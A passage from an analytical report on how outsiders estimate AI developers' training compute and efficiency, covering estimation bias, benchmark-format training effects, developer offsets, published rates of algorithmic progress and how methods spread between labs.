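His old guess was 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens per parameter, which gives 3.0 × 10²⁶. His new guess is 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which gives 7.3 × 10²⁵, about a quarter as much. Because the calculation squares the parameter count, cutting the model's size by less than a third is enough to halve the estimate on its own.

Anthropic's prices were consistent with either version. Nesov made the smaller model fit the same prices and plausible margins by assuming that the chips serving it run at about 40% of their potential instead of 60 to 70%. He also now assumes that Anthropic trained with 16-bit numbers instead of the faster 8-bit ones. H100s run about half as fast with 16-bit numbers, so his estimate of the hardware fell only by half, from 50,000 chips to 25,000. All this is still guesswork, and he chose the new values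 partly to fit under Anthropic's ceiling. But the revision moves his estimate for the Opus 4 models from well above 10²⁶ FLOP to below it. California's and New York's laws use that threshold to define a frontier model, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

Nesov suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI both continue pretraining existing models and release the results under new names, and he guesses that Fable 5.2 is Fable 5 with more training. If so, Fable 5.2's training compute includes all of Fable 5's plus whatever was added later. An outsider who treats the two as separate runs could easily misplace one of them on the plot.

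### If every estimate is too high

Suppose that a developer's true curve is

S = A + β log₁₀ C

where β is the slope, and that the analyst's estimates for this developer are all too high by a factor k. The analyst then plots each model at C′ = kC. Since log₁₀ C = log₁₀ C′ − log₁₀ k, the fitted line is

S = (A − β log₁₀ k) + β log₁₀ C′

The line has the correct slope, β, but lies log₁₀ k decades (factors of ten) of compute too far to the right. The analyst therefore understates the developer's offset by that amount, or β log₁₀ k points. With k = 3 and β = 15, the error is 0.48 decades, or 7.2 points, and the developer looks a third as efficient as it is.

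If the developer then truthfully reports the compute of a new run, the analyst enters a true figure into a line fitted to inflated ones, and the forecast is 7.2 points too low. The errors would cancel if the analyst estimated the new run's compute in the old way, because that estimate would also be three times too high. An agreement that requires developers to declare new runs would therefore cause this forecasting error even though it supplied better data. Asking developers to declare the compute of their past models too would fix the problem.

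Partial pooling slightly reduces the error from a wrong compute estimate. Developer R's models beat the field by an average of 6 points. If the analyst had overestimated their compute threefold, they would seem to trail it by 1.2. With a weight of 0.75 on the developer's own record, the pooled offset would be −0.9 instead of 4.5, and the forecast for a declared run would be 5.4 points too low, compared with 7.2 without pooling.

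If the analyst instead overestimates everyone's compute equally, the field's line moves to the right along with the developer's. The developer's offset from the field is then correct, but forecasts for declared runs are still too low by the full 7.2 points. In practice the errors are probably uneven, because outsiders can calculate the compute of open-weight models fairly well but have to guess for closed ones. If the guesses are too high, as Kaplan indicates they were for Claude, closed developers look less efficient relative to open ones such as DeepSeek than they really are.

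The same bias affects estimates of compute from capability. On the inflated line, a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP appears to have used 1.5 × 10²⁶, which could again lead the analyst to wrongly suspect a breach.

Anthropic's disclosure gives no evidence that k was the same for every model. If outsiders estimated the compute of a company's older models correctly but overestimated that of its newer ones, their estimate of the slope will be wrong too. Suppose two models' true compute differs by one decade and the true slope is 15. If an analyst has the older model's compute right but the newer one's 4.2 times too high, as in Nesov's revision, the models will appear to be 1.62 decades apart, and the estimated slope will fall to 9.3.

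### If the estimates are wrong at random

Compute estimates that are too high for some models and too low for others flatten the slope of the line relating capability to compute, however many models the analyst has, although the errors roughly average out in the line's height.

This happens because the models with the highest estimated compute include more than their share of overestimates. Their true compute is lower than it appears, and so are their scores for that position on the plot. At the other end, underestimated models score better than their apparent compute would suggest. The line tilts towards the horizontal. When the errors are independent of the true values, the fitted slope in a large sample is

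fitted slope = β × σ² / (σ² + e²)

where σ is the spread (standard deviation) of the models' true log₁₀ C and e is the typical error in the estimates. With a true spread of 0.7 decades and errors of 0.3, which is about a factor of two either way, the fraction is 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%. A true slope of 15 appears as 12.7. For a run one and a half decades above the average model, the forecast would be 3.5 points too low.

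An analyst who knows the typical error can correct the fitted slope by dividing it by this fraction. The corrected slope is the right one for a new run whose compute is truthfully declared. If the analyst has only another noisy estimate, from similar models and with similar error, the uncorrected, flatter slope forecasts better, because a high estimate is again likely to be an overestimate.

Errors in the compute estimates flatten the slope more when the models used similar amounts of compute. Epoch AI's table includes three DeepSeek models released between May 2025 and April 2026, with 4.0, 4.2 and 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a standard deviation of only about 0.2 decades. If the true standard deviation is 0.2, errors of 0.1 decades reduce the slope to 80% of its true value, and errors of 0.3 reduce it to 31%. Sampling noise distorts a slope from three models even more than this flattening does, so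 the flattening matters most for the shared slope that the analyst borrows from the field.

Some errors don't flatten the slope. If an analyst knows only a model's size class and enters the average compute for that class, the estimates vary less than the true values. The points scatter more widely around the line, but its slope stays about right. Real estimates presumably contain both kinds of error, so the 84% is a rough guide to the size of the effect.

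The fit should exclude the Llama 2 equivalents that Ruan and colleagues calculate for closed models. A model plotted at its equivalent falls on Llama 2's line by construction, so including it would make the fit look tighter without adding any information about the developer.

### How firm is a capability score?

Outsiders can test a released model directly, but Epoch AI's intervals for capability scores are still fairly wide. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores 149.7, with an interval from 146.9 to 156.9. If scores rise 15 points with each tenfold increase in compute, that ten-point range corresponds to a nearly fivefold difference in compute. The intervals also tend to extend further above the score than below it. GPT-5.5 Pro, for example, scores 161.3, with an interval from 158.4 to 170.3. Part of this uncertainty is probably shared by all the models, because GPT-5 has an interval of 147 to 156 even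 though Epoch AI fixed its score at 150 to set the scale. Shared error matters less for a curve, which depends on the differences between scores.

Epoch AI moved the ECI to a Bayesian statistical model in November 2026, and this change in method is another reason to refit a curve from the current scores.

Scores also depend on how the tester runs the model. Reasoning models do better when allowed to think for longer, and developers offer several settings. Epoch AI's table lists Claude Opus 4.6 with no thinking, with limits of 32,000, 64,000 and 120,000 thinking tokens, and at maximum effort, under a single index score of 155.6. It also lists GPT-5.5 at low and very high effort under one score. Training compute doesn't include the thinking a model does when answering, so an analyst who compares one developer's models at maximum effort with another's at low effort will mistake part of the difference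 for training efficiency.

In Anthropic's own comparison on the AECI, its Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4. But as 机器之心 points out, Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and the OpenAI models in their public one, which could account for some or all of the three-point gap. For a single developer's curve, the remedy is to use the same tester and comparable settings for every model, but this is difficult when the older models had no such settings.

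### Models trained for the test

A developer can also look efficient because its training resembled the test. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this training on the test task. The developer includes material of the same type as the test, such as multiple-choice questions or worked arithmetic problems, or chooses its training text by checking which mixture raises benchmark scores. They consider this legitimate, or at least unavoidable, and distinguish it from cheating by training on the test data, where the test questions themselves have leaked into the training text.

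They tested 56 base models, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, and calculated the compute of each from its parameters and tokens. They then fitted the equation

accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + noise

Here r is the accuracy of random guessing and c is the log compute at which models begin to beat it. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023, when developers began to report such practices, and 0 for older ones. (It is not the number of parameters here.) The coefficient θ is therefore the advantage of newer models at equal compute. It was 7 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 19 on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. On a plot of scores against compute, this advantage looks like a large gain in efficiency.

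To correct for this, they gave every model the same extra preparation before testing it. They fine-tuned each model (trained it a little further) on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and on about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved a lot and the newer ones only a little. The newer models' advantage fell to half a percentage point on both tests, too small to distinguish from zero.

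Extra training might hide real differences between models, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also tested whether it could create a similar gap. They fine-tuned copies of older models on the same material. The copies beat the originals by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, close to the advantage of the newer models. Giving both groups the full preparation removed this gap too. Task training is therefore enough to produce a gap of about the same size as the original, though other factors may also have contributed to the original.

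Another experiment makes leaked questions an unlikely explanation. The standard procedure for ARC and HellaSwag, two other benchmarks, scores a model by which answer it assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant advantage under this procedure. Given the same questions in MMLU's format, with four lettered options, they led by 11 to 12 points. If they had memorised the answers, they would have led in both formats, so their advantage came from being better at multiple choice.

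Differences between developers shrank in the same way. Before the correction, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models scored well above Meta's Llama 2 at equal compute. The Pythia models, which an open research group trained on text with little test-like material, did no better than chance. After the correction, all three families followed nearly the same line. An analyst using the raw scores would have given Alibaba a large positive offset and concluded that extra compute did not improve Pythia.

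The correction also makes a curve easier to fit, because the analyst can use smaller models to estimate the slope. With no extra training, the older models beat chance on MMLU only from about 10²² FLOP, and a straight line in log compute explained 63% of the variation in their scores. After 64,000 training examples, they beat chance from about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and the line explained 95%.

Whether an analyst should apply the correction depends on the forecast. If the developer will keep training for the same sort of test, its raw offset is a sound basis for predicting its next score on that test. Training on a lot of mathematics also makes a model better at mathematics, and a government worried about a particular skill should count gains in it. But an offset that comes from skill at the multiple-choice format would mislead anyone trying to predict what the developer's next model can do outside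 such tests.

The experiment covers models trained with at most about 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the current frontier. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found similar results on five harder benchmarks and for 36 instruction-tuned and chat models, but those models predate the heavy use of reinforcement learning, which trains models on graded tasks far more intensively. The correction also requires fine-tuning the model, which is easy with open weights but depends on what the developer allows for a closed model. Without that access, an analyst can ask the model the same questions in several formats, or use new tests of an unfamiliar type, and check whether the developer's advantage persists.

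## How much do developers differ, and how much do one developer's models differ?

The worked example for Developer R assumed that developers typically differ by 6 points at equal compute, and that one developer's models differ by about as much. In the most direct test so far, Mertens and colleagues measured both differences in real models. They found large differences between developers and even larger ones between models from the same developer.

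### The MIT regression

The study covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Most come from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ran the same tests on thousands of open-weight models, and the researchers added closed models from other sources. Each model has a score, corrected for random guessing, on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Training compute is calculated with the usual formula, 6ND.

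Many of the models are modified copies of one another. The study's 770 leaderboard models come from only 211 base models, and the study normally gives a copy the same compute figure as its base. Two copies of the same base can therefore have equal compute figures but quite different scores.

The full regression includes compute, a developer offset, an effect for the model's release period and a residual. The three release periods last twelve, nine and nine months, and their effects account for progress shared by the whole field. Ten major developers each have their own offset. The rest are grouped as small, medium or large, with the small group as the baseline.

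Mertens and colleagues then used a Shapley decomposition, which adds the ingredients to the regression in every possible order and averages how much each one improves the fit. Compute accounted for 32% of the variation in scores among all 809 models, and 45% among the 122 from major developers. Developer offsets accounted for 14 to 18% in those two samples. When the researchers split the major developers' models into two halves by size, which left less variation in compute within each half, the developer offsets' share reached 34% in one of them. Period effects never accounted for more than 10%.

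| Sample | Models | Slope (log-odds per tenfold compute) | Variation left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 809 | 0.79 | 47% |
| Major developers | 122 | 0.89 | 36% |
| Major developers, smaller models | 61 | 1.10 | 32% |
| Major developers, larger models | 61 | 0.47 | 39% |

The slope for larger models is less than half the slope for smaller ones. Starting from a score of 50%, ten times more compute raises it to 69% using the slope for all models, but only to 61% using the slope for larger ones. An analyst forecasting a frontier run should probably use the slope for larger models, although some of the flattening may come from overestimating the compute of the biggest closed models.

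### Which developers get the most from their compute?

All ten major developers scored higher than small developers at equal compute. For each offset, the compute factor in the table is how many times as much compute a small developer would need to get the same score.

| Developer | Offset (log-odds) | Standard error | Compute factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.41 | 0.07 | 61 |
| Microsoft | 1.41 | 0.09 | 60.5 |
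| 01.AI | 1.07 | 0.16 | 23 |
| xAI | 0.89 | 0.75 | 13 |
| OpenAI | 0.81 | 0.69 | 10 |
| Anthropic | 0.74 | 0.66 | 8.7 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 0.67 | 0.20 | 7.0 |
| Google | 0.63 | 0.20 | 6.2 |
| Meta | 0.54 | 0.28 | 4.8 |
| DeepSeek | 0.28 | 0.22 | 2.3 |

The ranking puts Microsoft and Nvidia ahead of OpenAI and Anthropic at training language models, which few people would expect. This is largely because Microsoft and Nvidia mostly released small models. Mertens and colleagues suggest that developers can experiment more often at small scale, and that a given proportional improvement is a smaller absolute gain there. They also found that developers' compute factors fell by 6.6 for each tenfold increase in model size, but with only ten developers the estimate was too imprecise to be statistically significant.

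Small models can also benefit from compute that the formula misses. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and training what was left to imitate the original. Counting only this last step, Minitron used 10²¹·⁴ FLOP and scored 18% on MMLU-Pro. Google's older Flan-UL2 used 50 times as much compute, 10²³·¹ FLOP, and scored 16.6%.

A factor of 60 measured on small models may not apply to large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) treats the advantage of one training method over another as a function f(C), where the better method needs only C/f(C) compute to match the worse method's performance at C. If f changes with C, a multiplier measured at one scale won't hold at every other scale. Nvidia's own record suggests how much this can matter. Its offset is the highest of the ten in the full sample but the lowest among the larger models, at least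 2 log-odds below that of every other major developer.

For OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the standard errors are nearly as large as the offsets. Within one standard error, OpenAI's compute factor could be anywhere from 1.4 to 79. The errors are probably this large because these three developers' models used so much more compute than the small developers' models. The slope has a standard error of 0.19, and an error of that size shifts the comparison by 0.6 to 0.8 log-odds across a compute gap of three or four orders of magnitude.

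The low standard errors for Microsoft and Nvidia understate the uncertainty in their offsets. Mertens and colleagues clustered the errors by developer. A developer's residuals add up to zero once it has its own offset, so clustering this way leaves out the noise from averaging only a few of its models.

An analyst would do better to compare frontier developers with one another, because an error in the slope then largely cancels. Among the larger models, xAI ranked first, followed by OpenAI and Anthropic, with Google and DeepSeek further back. The gap between xAI and DeepSeek was 0.4 log-odds, equivalent to a sevenfold difference in compute at the large-model slope of 0.47.

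DeepSeek's low position may be partly due to an error in its compute estimate. The study lists DeepSeek-V3 at 10²⁵·⁸ FLOP, which is what the formula gives for all 685 billion parameters and roughly 15 trillion training tokens. But the model uses only about 37 billion parameters on each token. Counting only those gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a nineteenth as much. On the study's main slope, using the lower figure would move the model up by a full log-odds unit relative to the line.

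### A 41-fold spread within one developer

The most important result for calibration is how much models still differed after Mertens and colleagues accounted for compute, period and developer. In this remaining variation, major developers' models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, the gap was 186-fold.

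To turn 41 into a forecast range, take its logarithm and multiply by the slope:

log₁₀ 41 × 0.79 ≈ 1.61 × 0.79 ≈ 1.27 log-odds

If the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile is symmetrical, it is therefore about ±0.64 log-odds around the developer's line. A model predicted to score 50% could plausibly score from 35% to 65%, and one predicted to score 80% could score from 68% to 88%. One model in five would fall outside the range. The calculation also assumes that the analyst knows the model's compute and the developer's offset.

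When estimating compute from a score, a spread of ±0.64 log-odds corresponds to a factor of 6.4 in compute either way. At the large-model slope of 0.47, the factor would be 23. One MMLU-Pro score is therefore very weak evidence about whether a model broke a compute limit.

The residual includes anything about a model that the regression doesn't track, such as specialisation in code or mathematics, better fine-tuning, or an error in the compute figure. It also includes changes in a developer's performance over time, because Mertens and colleagues had too few models per developer to estimate changing offsets and used a single offset for the whole period. A developer that improved steadily from 2023 to 2025 would have negative residuals at first and positive ones later. A developer's general-purpose flagships may therefore scatter less than 41-fold, especially if they come out close together.

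A composite index should also give a narrower spread than one benchmark, since a model that is unusually good at one test is often ordinary at others. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reduced scores on six benchmarks to their principal components. The first three components captured about 95% of the variation, but only the first rose clearly with compute.

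Even so, the two spreads can replace the invented ones in Developer R's fit. If the residuals are normally distributed, a 41-fold gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles implies a standard deviation of 0.50 log-odds. The ten developer offsets have a standard deviation of 0.36, part of which is estimation error. On Developer R's scale, where a tenfold increase in compute adds 15 points, the standard deviations are 9.4 points between models and 6.9 points between developers. With three models, the weight on the developer's own record falls from 0.75 to 0.62, and the pooled offset falls from 4.5 points to 3.7.

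Microsoft and Nvidia account for much of the spread between developers. Without them, the standard deviation of the offsets would be 0.24 log-odds, or 4.5 points, and Developer R's pooled offset would be 2.4 points. An analyst whose rival competes at the frontier should probably assume a standard deviation closer to 0.24.

### Does it matter who trained the model?

The offsets are probably real. Mertens and colleagues replaced their three periods with quarters, and then with a smooth trend over time, and the developer estimates stayed similar. So the differences don't seem to come from some companies releasing their models later than others. An analyst who ignored the offsets would make the same error for every model a company released.

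But the study also concludes that compute explains 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier. MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026), a short summary of the work, attributes that share to "scale alone". If that share applied to forecasting a rival's models, the field's curve would predict nearly all of their capability, and the rival's offset would be a minor correction.

The percentage refers more narrowly to compute's share of an individual model's score. Mertens and colleagues divided the scores of the best model of the first period, Llama 2 70B, and the best of the last, GPT-4.5, into contributions from each term of the regression. Compute contributed 77% of the first score and 88% of the second. The published coefficients reproduce both figures if compute's contribution is measured from about 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the figures appear to include all the gains from tiny models to the frontier. Measuring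 from 10²² FLOP instead would cut Llama 2 70B's share to about 52%, without changing the forecast for any model.

The comparison between the two models avoids this problem, but it depends heavily on GPT-4.5's compute. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, or 2.5 log-odds. Compute contributed +2.9, more than the whole rise, while shared progress added 0.7 and the change of developer added 0.3. The model-specific residual subtracted 1.3, so GPT-4.5 looks very inefficient for an OpenAI model.

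OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-4.5's training compute. The study estimates it at 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, eight times Epoch AI's speculative figure for the later Grok 4. For large closed models such as GPT-4.5, Mertens and colleagues relied on estimates from the website LifeArchitect, whose *Models Table* counts all of a model's parameters even if the model uses only a fraction of them on each token. The current version lists GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 at 3 trillion parameters each, and every Claude Opus from 4.1 to 4.8 at 5 trillion, so these are clearly rough guesses. An overestimate for GPT-4.5 would lead the study to attribute too much capability to compute and would make the model look inefficient, which is consistent with the results.

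Because these estimates were uncertain, Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 16 models that depended on them. The best late model was then DeepSeek-V3, at 73.2%, and compute contributed 1.5 of the roughly 1.8 log-odds rise. This check is not fully independent, because the compute figure used for DeepSeek-V3 counts every parameter. Counting only the parameters it uses on each token, with the same slope, would reduce compute's contribution to about 0.5, roughly a quarter of the rise. Refitting the regression with corrected figures would also change the slope, so the true share is hard to guess.

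The field's curve explains most of the difference in capability between models whose compute differs a thousandfold. A forecast for a rival's next run usually covers a much smaller step. Ten times more compute adds 0.79 log-odds on the main slope or 0.47 on the large-model slope, while two models from one developer typically differ by about 0.5 log-odds.

Knowing which developer trained a model improves a single forecast only a little. Without that knowledge, the spread between developers and the spread among one developer's models combine to ±0.79 log-odds, so a predicted 50% becomes a range of 31 to 69%. Knowing the developer's offset exactly narrows the range to 35 to 65%. The offset helps more in predicting the average of a developer's next ten models, because the models' individual residuals mostly cancel out while the offset remains.

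These figures may be out of date for the models that now matter most. The data end in March 2025, and the study left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because it lacked data on the compute they used while answering. Adding them made frontier progress look less dependent on scale, though compute remained the largest factor.

Zhang and colleagues estimated the score that only 2% of models exceed at a given level of pretraining compute, which they call a capability boundary. At 10²⁴ FLOP, it is 56% on MMLU-Pro. They then tested about 2,400 more open-weight models, released up to March 2026, and the earlier boundaries still held on most benchmarks, with mathematics the main exception. The relation between compute and MMLU-Pro scores may therefore have stayed fairly stable for open models. This is weak evidence about closed developers, which account for most of the frontier.

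An analyst concerned with the highest score a rival could achieve, rather than its most likely score, could use such a boundary instead of the average line. The boundary predicts what a given amount of compute can achieve with good training after pretraining, and individual models often score well below it.

### What explains the differences at equal compute?

In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) tried to explain why models of the same size and training length score differently. They collected 92 open base models from 2019 to 2024 and recorded each one's architecture and mix of training text, such as the percentages of web pages, code, books and academic writing. They then trained a score predictor on some of the models and tested it on the rest, first using only parameter and token counts as inputs, then adding architecture and text mix.

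On MMLU, guessing the median score for every model gave an average error of 12.3 percentage points. Predicting scores from parameters and training tokens reduced the error to 4.0 points, and adding design choices reduced it to 3.5. Adding design choices helped more on HumanEval, a programming test, where the error fell from 8.1 points to 6.9, and most on Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where it fell from 9.5 to 6.9. Across all the benchmarks, design choices reduced the error by 3 to 28%. Most of the difference between models at equal scale remained unexplained, perhaps because broad categories like "web" and "code" don't capture how carefully a developer filtered the text.

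Among the choices that Liu and colleagues could measure, data mattered more than architecture. Models trained on a larger share of code did better at programming, but above about 20 to 25% code they did worse on tests of ordinary language. A share of 15 to 25% seemed the best compromise. Common architectural options had small effects, the largest being about 3 percentage points, after a correction for publication bias, for a way of sharing memory between parts of the model. Training on more code can therefore give a developer a positive offset on programming and a negative one on language.

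These are correlations among models that differ in many ways at once, so Liu and colleagues also trained small models of 460 million parameters on different data mixtures. The results largely matched the predictions about code. But the main study had few models above 50 billion parameters, and its predictor was built to interpolate within the range of the data, so its exact figures may not apply to frontier runs.

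Training after pretraining probably explains some of the spread within a developer, and base models can't show its effects. Zhang and colleagues found that base models already scored close to the capability boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH Level 5 and on following instructions. Differences in later training can therefore affect mathematics scores more than MMLU-Pro scores, which is consistent with the wider spread on mathematics (186-fold, compared with 41-fold on MMLU-Pro).

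An outsider can learn something about a rival's private data mix from what its models write. Liu and colleagues had each model write 5,000 to 10,000 passages with no prompt except a marker for the start of a text, then had another language model sort the passages into categories. The share of web-like passages correlated at 0.92 with the actual share of web pages in the training text. Microsoft's Phi models produced unusually many question words, which suggests that their training text contained a lot of questions and answers. This may help explain Microsoft's high offset. The technique works on base models with open weights, but closed developers usually offer only the finished assistant, whose later training changes what it writes.

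## How fast does compute efficiency improve, and how much of the gain is a developer's own?

The curve for Developer R describes how well the company used compute when it trained those three models. A year later it will probably have better data and methods, so a new model will tend to score above the old line at equal compute. If the compute needed for a given score falls by a factor g each year, then after t years the line has risen by

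rise = β × t × log₁₀ g

where β is the slope. At a slope of 15 points, a threefold yearly gain raises the line by about 7 points a year, and a sixtyfold gain raises it by 27. Researchers have published rates at both ends of that range, partly because they were measuring different things.

### Published rates

The threefold figure is the oldest. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated it from 231 models spanning 2012 to 2023, using how well each one predicted standard collections of text. They assumed that the N parameters and D training tokens of a model built t years later were worth

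N × e^(at) and D × e^(bt)

at the earlier date, and they fitted a and b along with the usual relation between size, data and loss. Compute is proportional to N × D, so effective compute grows at the rate a + b. They found that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every 8 months, or 2.8-fold a year, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. This is a historical figure for pretraining alone. It covers the switch to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, but no gains from later stages of training.

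The 2025 *Rosetta Stone* paper by Ho and colleagues, which measures capability instead of loss, estimates that compute efficiency improves about sixfold a year. It uses the average LLaMA slope of 0.168 to subtract the effect of compute from the scores of frontier models. The remainder rose by 0.297 capability units a year, which is equivalent to multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

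The estimated rate depends heavily on the slope. LLaMA 2's slope gives a fourfold rate and LLaMA 3.1's gives a twentyfold one. With statistical error included, the range runs from 1 to 50. But an analyst forecasting a score needs the yearly gain in score, which varies much less. It is 0.26 units with the LLaMA 2 slope and 0.40 with the LLaMA 3.1 slope. The rate and the slope should come from the same source, because combining the twentyfold rate with the LLaMA 2 slope would give 0.60 units a year, more than either fit supports.

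The highest rates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Scher divided an index that averages ten benchmarks into score levels. For each level, Scher fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. Between 2023 and 2025, the compute needed fell 16-fold a year at the median level and nearly 60-fold in a weighted average.

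This is the rate at which developers catch up to a level that another model has already reached. They can do so with little compute by distilling a stronger model, but the usual compute figures leave out what it took to train that model. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger BERT's capabilities with about 3% of the compute. A developer at the frontier can't save compute this way because it has no stronger model to distill.

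Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, objected that two inefficient models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, were driving Scher's result. If the first model to reach a capability level used an enormous amount of compute, the next efficient model to reach it makes progress look very fast. When Scher reran the analysis without the two models, the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. Shah accepted that he had been wrong about the two models but still distrusted the method, because its results for individual levels ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. Training for the tests and thinking at length before answering also make the newer models look more efficient than they are.

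Scher also acknowledges that picking the model with the least compute at each level favours models whose compute figures are too low. An early version of the analysis gave about 200-fold because a few figures were wrong. Scher and Shah still made fairly similar forecasts when asked, in effect, how much less compute a model would need to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp a year after its September 2025 release. Scher forecast 20-fold less and Shah about 13-fold.

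| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly gain | Points a year at a slope of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pretraining loss, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 7 |
| Ho and colleagues | Capability of frontier models | 6-fold (range 1 to 50) | 12 |
| Epoch AI | Best guess, including post-training | 10-fold (80% interval 2 to 50) | 15 |
| MIRI | Catching up to a fixed capability, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60-fold | 18 to 27 |

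For a frontier developer's next large run, a rate of six- to tenfold a year seems a reasonable starting point. The catch-up rate is more useful for estimating the smallest undeclared run that could reach a known level of capability. At 16-fold a year, a capability that took 10²⁶ FLOP to reach would take about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year later, below the EU's notification threshold of 10²⁵.

A single developer's compute efficiency can also improve at roughly the catch-up rate. Scher found that Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed its Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, with about a tenth of the compute. That is equivalent to a 40-fold efficiency gain per year. The newer model had the advantage of thinking before it answered, but the two base models were also close in capability.

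### Shared and private gains

A developer's line can rise because the whole field has improved or because the developer has found something of its own:

rise in the developer's line = rise in the field's line + change in the developer's offset

An analyst can estimate the rise in the field's line even if the rival releases nothing for a year, because other developers' models provide evidence about it. Mertens and colleagues, for example, found a shared gain of 7.5-fold, or roughly 3.5-fold a year. The analyst can detect a change in the rival's offset only from the rival's own new models.

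When models come from different developers, a difference in offset can look like progress. Ho and colleagues point out that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. If that gain came from one month of progress, efficiency would be improving 5¹²-fold, or about 240 million-fold, a year. It is much more likely that OpenAI was already more efficient than xAI.

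Many published rates were estimated by ignoring differences in efficiency between developers. The 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues implicitly assumed that all developers were equally efficient at any given date. According to Epoch AI, the researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this could bias the estimate in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times lower. Even the part of the correction that applies to all developers is therefore less certain than one would expect from the number of models behind it.

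The private part is harder to measure. Suppose that Developer R's first three models beat the field's line by an average of 6 points, and that its next three beat the updated line by an average of 12. The apparent private gain is 6 points, equivalent to 2.5 times the compute. If individual models typically differ by 6 points from their developer's line, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

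6 × √(1/3 + 1/3) ≈ 4.9 points

A private gain of 6 points could therefore easily be noise. A gain would have to be about 10 points, equivalent to 4.5 times the compute, to reach two standard errors. An analyst with three models per generation can detect a major private breakthrough but will probably miss the private gain from an ordinary year.

Developers try to keep their gains private. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, leaves out most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic redacted that evidence, saying it aimed to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers.

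But methods still spread between developers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes researchers changing employers, gossiping, and reconstructing a rival's method from public information. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several developers had their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. One of them, DeepSeek-R1, took an estimated 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, compared with a speculative estimate of 4 × 10²⁵ for o1.

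Copying still takes time and money. A developer that learned a rival's method on the day of release would need to complete a new training run, which might take three months. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI also continue to use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so copying evidently hasn't replaced their own research.

A developer can also train on a rival's outputs without knowing how the rival's model works. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that the technique can reduce the compute needed several-fold across a broad range of tasks, though probably not tenfold. The savings are limited because small models can't learn everything from those outputs. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond. After training on its outputs, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%,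 and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%.

Because of these spillovers, a developer's offset can change over time. If Developer R leads because of a method that others copy within a year, the field's line will rise towards R's and the offset will shrink. An analyst who raises the field's line but keeps R's full offset will forecast too high a score for R. If a developer relies on a rival's outputs, its offset depends partly on continued access to the rival's models. The offset could shrink if the rival restricted its best models to selected customers, which is more likely if the two distrust each other.

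### Better data or better model design?

The gains that Patel and Han found, 12-fold from data and 3.7-fold from model design, measure shared progress more directly because their experiment used only public designs and public text. The designs ranged from GPT-2, released in 2019, to OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The text ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages linked in upvoted Reddit posts, to far larger collections such as Ultra-FineWeb. Ultra-FineWeb was filtered from web text using a classifier trained to predict which pages would improve a model.

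Pretraining loss isn't comparable between models trained on different text, so Patel and Han scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The gains from text and design were mostly independent, since the sum of a text effect and a design effect accounted for 88% of the variation in scores. A developer with unusually good private data could therefore probably combine that advantage with the best public design.

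Multiplying the two gains gives 44-fold over six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. A rougher calculation gives a similar answer. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical essay from February 2026, considers nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. It costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. The essay guesses that this roughly 600-fold saving came from four sources:

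- 6-fold from cheaper hardware
- 2.5-fold from software that uses the hardware better
- 5-fold from better learning methods
- 8-fold from better data

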